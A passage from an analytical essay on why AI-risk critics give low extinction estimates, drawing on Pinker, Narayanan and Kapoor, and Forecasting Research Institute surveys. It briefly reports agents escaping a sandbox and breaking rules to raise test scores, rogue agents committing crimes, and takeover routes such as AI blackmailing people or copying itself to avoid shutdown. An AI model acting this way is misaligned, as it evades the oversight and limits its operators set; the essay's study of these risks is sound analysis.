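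This is good evidence that machines can meaningfully be called more or less intelligent, but weaker evidence that every ability will pass the human level at about the same time. If one factor explains 80% of the variance, the typical error in predicting a score from it is still about 45% of the spread in scores, since √0.2 ≈ 0.45. A strong correlation also wouldn't show how AI compares with people on any ability. Alexander accepts that AI is now better than people at many things and worse at others. He expects continued progress to make it better than people even in its weak areas, which is plausible but doesn't establish when that would happen.

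*On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, is a good reply to Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity. It argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't a single quantity either. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but contains little. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. Similarly, a machine could be better than people at everything that matters for taking over, even if nobody agreed on a single scale of intelligence.

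It doesn't answer his point about observation and experiment. A superintelligence would have to test a new virus or a new chip like anyone else, and some tests take months however clever the tester is. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could go from its first idea to world control in a week. But the need for experiments slows a dangerous project without making it harmless. The scientists of the Manhattan Project faced the same limit and still built an atomic bomb in about three years.

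### What Pinker's view no longer depends on

Pinker has a second argument, which would apply even if Alexander were right about intelligence. According to the Chinese news site IT Home, he thinks that doomsday scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He gives the example of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He argues that this scenario assumes a system that pursues one goal above all else, whereas a sensibly designed one would have to balance many.

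This usefully extends LeCun's no-motive premise. An AI that wants to cure a disease but also to obey the law, stay within its budget and stop when asked has much less reason to take over. This holds only if the AI gives those other goals enough weight. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk describes how the agents in the Hugging Face incident left their sandbox to look for solutions to the test problems OpenAI had set them. They showed no sign of wanting to rule anybody, but they broke the rules to pursue a high score, which is a small example of the fault exaggerated in the paperclip story.

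Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the debate with Bengio, made a related argument in a 2019 newspaper essay. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see that people wouldn't want a solution to climate change that killed them. It probably would see that, but knowing what people want doesn't guarantee that it would care. In September 2026 Mitchell blamed people for the unsafe test, but that comment doesn't establish what she would expect from a superintelligence.

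Pinker's history is a better guide to the basis of his estimate than his arguments are. IT Home reports that he now admits he underestimated how capable LLMs would become and didn't expect AI companies to be so reckless. Yet he still considers the extinction risk exaggerated, as he did in 2018. If his low estimate had depended mainly on LLMs being weak, it should have risen a lot. He gave no number at either time, so it may have risen somewhat, but it probably rests mostly on the no-motive premise.

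In comments that *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, he also accused pessimists of building long chains of abstract argument from dubious assumptions. The complaint applies to any estimate that multiplies many uncertain steps, and it is a fair reason to distrust a confident prediction of doom. It is a weaker objection to the views of someone like Alexander, who thinks humanity will probably survive.

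The two men may also be talking about different dates. Pinker notes that Alexander hasn't put a date on his estimate, but adds that when "AI 2027" was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year. That was their most likely year for very powerful AI to arrive, and the killing in the passage Pinker quotes happens three years later. Their median dates were later still. If nothing terrible has happened by January 2028, that will be some evidence against the scenario's schedule but very little against Alexander's undated estimate of one in five.

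### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more developed account of a world with advanced AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but remained tools. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, but they describe a future with AI far more advanced than today's. In that future, people and organizations keep control of AI, and controlling it makes up a growing share of people's work.

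Narayanan and Kapoor separate a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model may be capable of running an electrical grid, but it has no power over the grid until someone connects it. On this view, people can let capabilities grow and still be careful about what they connect models to. The Hugging Face case complicates this view, because agents there gained access that nobody meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this calls for better security, just as an intrusion by human hackers would, and that no agent has yet turned such access into lasting control.

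Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends little on the faults of LLMs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that anyone who had moved toward their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood it. They do study LLMs' faults, and in February 2026 they published a paper on the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. But if a much more reliable model came out tomorrow, they would still expect its effects to arrive slowly.

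These critics do rely on a long timeline for AI's effects, rather than for its arrival. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from building products that use it, and both from businesses and individuals deciding to adopt those products. Each step takes its own time, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor sum up one of their essays with the claim that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. An early arrival of advanced AI would therefore change their forecast much less than unexpectedly fast adoption would.

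Slow adoption supports a low risk estimate for 2036 better than it supports one for 2100. If advanced AI existed in 2035 and took 40 years to spread through the economy, people would depend on it everywhere by 2075, with 25 years of the century left. A low estimate for those years has to rest on the argument that people will still be in control. AI companies are an exception to slow adoption, since they can use a new model in their own research on the day it is ready. A takeover that began inside one of them wouldn't depend on how quickly other institutions, such as hospitals and banks, adopted AI.

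Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. A median outcome without a catastrophe is compatible with a 1% risk or a 30% risk, so their essay isn't an argument for near-zero risk.

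These critics decline on principle to give a probability. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from July 2024, describes P(doom) figures as speculation made to look quantitative. It acknowledges that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus objected in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets us find out who is usually right about AI progress. That is true of forecasts about next year's models, but it helps less with extinction, because nobody could check the forecast if extinction happened.

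Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between them. He agrees that little empirical evidence supports the figures but allows that expert guesses may still be the best evidence available. He recommends that policymakers also use other ways of describing uncertainty. For example, one could ask Narayanan and Kapoor which events would convince them that people were losing control, instead of asking for a percentage.

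### Doubt without a low estimate, and a low estimate without doubt

Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's design, shares his doubt that LLMs will ever reach superintelligence. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the brain, to get there. He still rates the danger high, arguing that a small group could develop the new method quickly once it had the main idea, and that the resulting system would by default pursue its goals ruthlessly. On this view, the weakness of LLMs is little comfort, because people might get little practice with the dangerous kind of AI before it became very powerful.

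Byrnes and LeCun both doubt that LLMs will lead to advanced AI, but they disagree about risk. They differ on how fast the successor to LLMs would improve and whether designers could give it safe objectives, and LLMs' failures on puzzles cannot settle either question. If LeCun came to agree with Byrnes on both, he could have a high P(doom) without changing his view of LLMs.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist, so his low estimate of the risk can't depend on AGI being far off. He told Mounk that he ranked extinction by AI with the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow, and that people fear it mainly because of films. He takes biological warfare and possibly nuclear war more seriously. The comparison with aliens is weak, because people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build advanced AI and nothing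 similar makes an alien landing more likely. Still, Kaplan's view shows that someone can think the risk is very low without doubting what AI can do.

For some people the doubt does matter. The writer Erik Hoel warned about AI early on, then became more skeptical after GPT-4 because he found the models to be bad writers and thinkers. In *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026), he says the past summer changed his mind again because AI had solved some of the greatest open problems in mathematics and, by his count, rogue agents had committed at least 20 felonies. He now wants voters and their representatives to take power away from the AI companies immediately. His concern rose and fell with his opinion of the models, as one would expect of someone who relies on the distant-arrival or incapacity premise.

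### The critics and the four premises

In the table, "stated" means the critic has publicly put forward the premise, "inferred" means it is a natural reading of something they have said, and "unknown" means their statements don't support a confident reading. The last column lists reasons outside the four premises.

| Critic | Distant arrival | Incapacity | No motive | Limited harm | Other reasons |
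|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | stated, without a date | stated for current systems | stated for now and the near future | stated | people could unplug the machines |
| LeCun | stated for the next three years only | stated for current systems | stated | unknown | progress is gradual; people won't build dangerous AI |
| Jordan | inferred from "science fiction" | unknown | inferred from his account of Hugging Face | unknown | none clear |
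| Pinker | unknown since he revised his view of LLMs | inferred from the limits of observation and experiment | stated | unknown | safety engineering and human oversight |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | stated for large effects on society, not for invention | unknown | inferred from their view of AI as a tool | unknown | people keep control of what AI can affect |
| Mitchell | unknown | unknown | inferred from her 2019 essay | unknown | none clear |
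| Bender | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | rejects the question |

Bender's row is empty because she objects to who gets to frame the debate. Prospect quotes her complaint in the autumn about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle," in which reporters listen in awe to people from the industry and set their critics apart as skeptics. Inferring an entry from her views on meaning would attribute to her an argument she hasn't made.

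Marcus is the only critic in the table who has clearly argued that people would survive, so his case would be weakened least if machines turned out to seek control. LeCun and Pinker depend much more on the premise that machines would have no motive to do so. If an advanced AI did try to take over, LeCun would have to count on gradual progress to give people time to stop it, and Pinker on human oversight. Both would then be relying on AI companies they have called incompetent or reckless to be careful.

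## What surveys and forecasting studies show about the role of timelines

The critics seldom give separate figures for when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, but forecasting researchers have asked other people with low risk estimates for both figures. The closest thing to a direct test took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

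### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about risk

Eleven of the 22 participants were "skeptics" who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the Institute expected them to give more than 10%. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a forum, and summarized each other's views in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

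The skeptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians were paying more attention to AI risk, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

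Yet the groups agreed about when capable machines would arrive. Asked about "powerful AI," which outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, the median skeptic put its chance of existing by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of arrival gives a rough conditional estimate:

- Skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
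- Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

If the skeptics became certain that powerful AI would exist by 2100, their risk estimate would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point. On these figures, the chance of arrival explains none of the gap in risk estimates, since the skeptics thought arrival slightly more likely than the other group did.

Dividing the medians may not give the median conditional estimate, because the skeptic with the median risk estimate may not be the one with the median arrival estimate. A skeptic who put the risk at 0.12% because they gave powerful AI only a 1% chance could have a conditional estimate as high as 12%. But the published ranges limit this error, and the two groups remain far apart even without dividing medians. At least six of the eleven skeptics must have given powerful AI a 90% chance or more, and no skeptic ended with a risk estimate above 2%, so at least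 six had conditional estimates of about 2.2% or less (2 ÷ 0.9). At least six concerned participants put the overall risk at 20% or more, and their conditional estimates must be at least that high if powerful AI makes catastrophe more likely.

A more serious weakness is that powerful AI arriving "by 2100" could arrive in 2035 or in 2095. Suppose the concerned group expected it in 2035 and the skeptics expected it in 2080. That would leave 65 years of danger before 2100 in the first case and 20 in the second. At a constant yearly risk, the concerned group's 23% over 65 years would fall to about 8% over 20, which is still about 60 times the skeptics' conditional estimate.

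The Institute had picked these eleven people for their views on risk, not on timelines. If low risk estimates usually came from expecting advanced AI late, this group should have doubted that powerful AI would arrive this century. It didn't, although eleven people are too few to settle the matter.

### What the skeptics expected to come late

The same study contains the best evidence that timelines do matter. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never."

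Those dates are 405 years apart, but the question asks about power as well as technology. Someone who expects AI to remain an obedient tool has to answer "never," even if they think it will outperform every human by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that the question was hard to interpret because it didn't specify what to answer if people took the advice of AI systems that served them well, or gradually turned into machines themselves. The reader would have preferred to ask when AI would be as far ahead of people in ability as people are ahead of field mice.

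The study therefore has several versions of "arrival," and the groups' agreement depends on which one we use.

| What arrives | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI that nobody deploys widely, by 2100 | 20.4% | 4% |
| A year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

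The groups agreed about what AI would be able to do but disagreed about how much it would change the world. The skeptics resemble Narayanan and Kapoor in this respect.

The dates given in larger surveys also depend on how the question defines AI's arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years between a question about the automation of labor and one about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A critic could truthfully give either date as "when AI arrives."

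The Institute also asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of three very bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant gave 40%, but the two groups expected very different timing.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
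|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The disagreement is partly about dates, but very little of the skeptics' 7.6% was about extinction. They gave separate estimates for people using AI to cause extinction, AI causing it intentionally, and AI causing it by accident. Their three medians add up to less than 0.1%, compared with 15.5% for the concerned group. The skeptics' largest concern on the list, at 4%, was people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. The survey didn't ask about extinction alone after 2100, so the skeptics may have expected other kinds of disaster over the next thousand years.

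The skeptics' risk estimates also grew slowly as the deadline moved later. The first two rows add up to roughly a 20% chance of a very bad outcome by 2200. If the 7.6% had continued at the same yearly rate, it would have reached about 17%. Clara's estimate, which depended on a distant arrival date, went from 1% to 30% over the same extension, so the skeptics look much more like Elif.

The skeptics' low estimates relied partly on the expectation that people would survive. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group gave 32%, so the two groups still disagreed widely about events that would leave more than a billion survivors.

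### What the skeptics said about machines

A superforecaster who gives 0.1% may have no particular opinion of LLMs, so the skeptics' numbers can't be used as estimates of what Marcus or Bender believe. But some of the skeptics gave reasons similar to those of LLM critics. One, whom the study calls Eve, wrote that language models are "just that: models of language." Another, Gus, thought that AI needed new concepts to get beyond matching patterns, and so doubted that superintelligence was inevitable by 2100. Two skeptics said in follow-up interviews that they would change their views of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do, which is close to LeCun's position.

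When explaining the gap between powerful AI and 2450, the skeptics talked more about the last few percent of tasks. They said a system that beats people in 95% of cognitive domains could still fail at something essential, and compared this "long tail" to the rare situations that held back self-driving cars. They also thought that physical skill would take longer than cognitive skill, and that an AI would need it to gain control of resources. Ash doubted that most extinction scenarios could happen without great advances in robotics, perhaps from being "too aware of the foibles of machines" and how hard it is to keep them running.

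These are versions of the incapacity premise. Dean added another, that a system short of superintelligence couldn't deceive people well and would get caught. The concerned participants replied that an AI could pay, trick or blackmail people into doing its physical work, and could do much of the harm through computers alone. That reply is strongest for the early stages of a takeover, before an AI would have to manage without people.

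Some skeptics explicitly relied on time. James said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought advanced AI would take a while to arrive, then a while to become misaligned, and then a long time to kill everyone. Only the first delay is about when advanced AI arrives.

Gus's low estimate reflects several doubts combined. He put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, which he thought a few other skeptics would find high. His overall estimate was 0.5%. If the two figures are consistent and he had no other danger in mind, he gave everything else that had to go wrong a combined chance of about 3% (0.5 ÷ 15). That includes superintelligence arriving by 2100 and managing to kill people who were trying to stop it, and we can't tell how likely he thought each of these was.

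Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. The first three are close to the distant-arrival, no-motive and limited-harm premises, though the first concerns something well beyond advanced AI.

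They also found that the groups reasoned differently. Skeptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. To use invented numbers, if four independent things each have a 20% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all do is about 0.16%. If four independent things each have a 95% chance of going right, the chance that they all do is about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of disaster. Two people could reach estimates close to the groups' medians this way without disagreeing about timelines.

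### What would have changed their minds

The participants also considered 33 quick questions about events before 2030 and estimated how each would change their view of the risk. The skeptics expected that most evidence of strong AI would not raise their low estimates, which suggests that those estimates did not depend on AI being weak.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics who would worry more | Skeptics who wouldn't change |
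|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| AI reaches a specified level in coding | 5 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| AI writes and deploys better AI software without being asked | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In 2023, the skeptics said they would change their risk estimates far more if machines acted without permission than if machines did difficult work. By that account, the mathematical results of 2026 would not change most skeptics' estimates. These predictions are weaker evidence than a record of how the skeptics responded when the results came out, and some may have already allowed for the results because they thought them likely.

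One of the events most likely to reduce the disagreement was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic put the chance of such a finding by the end of 2030 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Nine of the eleven skeptics said it would worry them more. Kim's risk estimate would have risen from 0.02% to 5%. In 2026, METR judged that companies' internal agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment. That is closer to such a finding than the median skeptic seems to have expected, but it doesn't show that agents could survive attempts to shut them down.

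Even so, learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of that expected narrowing would have come from concerned participants becoming less worried if METR found nothing.

Another question came closer to asking about the arrival of transformative AI. Participants who thought 15% economic growth by 2070 was likely also tended to give high risk estimates, with a correlation of 0.72. But when the Institute asked the skeptics to assume that such growth would happen, five raised their estimates, four left them unchanged and two lowered them. Six of the eleven concerned participants became less worried. A participant called Stella pointed out that the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would be partly good news. The question is therefore a poor test of how people would react to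 advanced AI, but the responses do show that the correlation alone would be misleading evidence that expecting rapid change makes people worry.

### Field's survey of AI experts

The skeptics in that study were mostly professional-grade forecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) instead surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two-thirds of whom were academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

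| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
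| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The percentage who think advanced AI is distant is almost the same as the percentage who think its risks are overstated, but they may not be the same people. Field found that people who believed the risks are overstated also tended to believe that AI will be a tool without goals and that people can switch it off. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. In the opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent," advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

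Field describes the "too far away" answer as highly correlated with other beliefs too, but his diagram of the strongest correlations leaves it out. The five statements in the diagram are about goals, control and the seriousness of the risk. The diagram does include "timelines," but these are the dates by which people *want* AGI, not when they expect it. Respondents who wanted AGI soon were much more likely to think they could turn it off than those who never wanted it, but this isn't evidence of whether they thought it was near.

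The group averages suggest the same thing. People in industry were the most doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI, and the most likely to call the risks overstated. But compared with academics, they agreed less that AGI was too far away to worry about and more that it would be a tool without goals. Their low concern seems to depend at least as much on the belief that AGI would lack goals as on the belief that it is far away. The industry group had only about 18 people, so a few different answers could reverse these comparisons.

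Agreement with "too far away to be worth worrying about" is also hard to interpret because the statement combines a claim about timing with one about priority. 42% of respondents agreed with it, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both (42 + 77 − 100 = 19). These people may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. One respondent complained in a written answer that people blame catastrophic risk on rogue AI and overlook slow damage such as fake news and inequality.

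Another respondent said that LLMs lack the reasoning to produce new knowledge and have no motivations or objectives of their own. Someone who holds both beliefs could abandon the first after this year's results in mathematics and keep a low estimate of AI risk because of the second.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research explains some of the skepticism. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The Institute's skeptics are evidence against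 Field's explanation, because they studied the arguments for weeks and could summarize them well, but barely changed their minds.

The sample may not represent AI experts either. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, and people choose that career partly because of what they expect from AI. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covered a similar group, anyone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to become a leader in AI safety. Long timelines could therefore keep people out of the field even if timelines had little effect on the risk estimates of people already in it.

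### Forecasts for fast and slow progress

More recent forecasts come from a larger project, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, it considered AGI that could outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and expected it in 2047.

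Robins's estimate left open whether the superforecasters he deferred to were counting on AGI arriving late. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did. They predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. AI did so in 2025. By 2026 the superforecasters' dates for AGI were slightly earlier than the experts', so they no longer stand out for expecting slow progress.

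In its next survey, the panel estimated risk under different speeds of progress, which is close to giving conditional estimates. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

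| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Timelines matter to these experts, whose estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both said this is because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Clara's estimate rose fiftyfold when she learned that advanced AI was coming early. Even if machines match the best humans by 2030, the median expert sees only a 10% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century. The chance of it killing everyone would presumably be lower.

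The comparison probably understates the effect of AGI's arrival, because slow progress to 2030 doesn't mean slow progress to 2100. Many of the experts who answered for the slow scenario must have expected AGI a decade or two later and included some of its danger in their 2%. If asked about a century without AGI, the experts might have given a much smaller number, which would make the ratio larger.

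Experts and superforecasters thought smaller AI disasters were likely, but the public did not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes, which fits Marcus's worry about mediocre AI with too much access.

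The panel answered these questions between May 19 and June 10, before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, such as Navier–Stokes, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. AI solved one about a year after the survey. The panel's dates for AGI may well have moved closer since June, but the panel had already given separate answers for a scenario of rapid progress. If the median expert became convinced that progress was rapid, and kept the same conditional view, the estimate for 2100 would be 10%.
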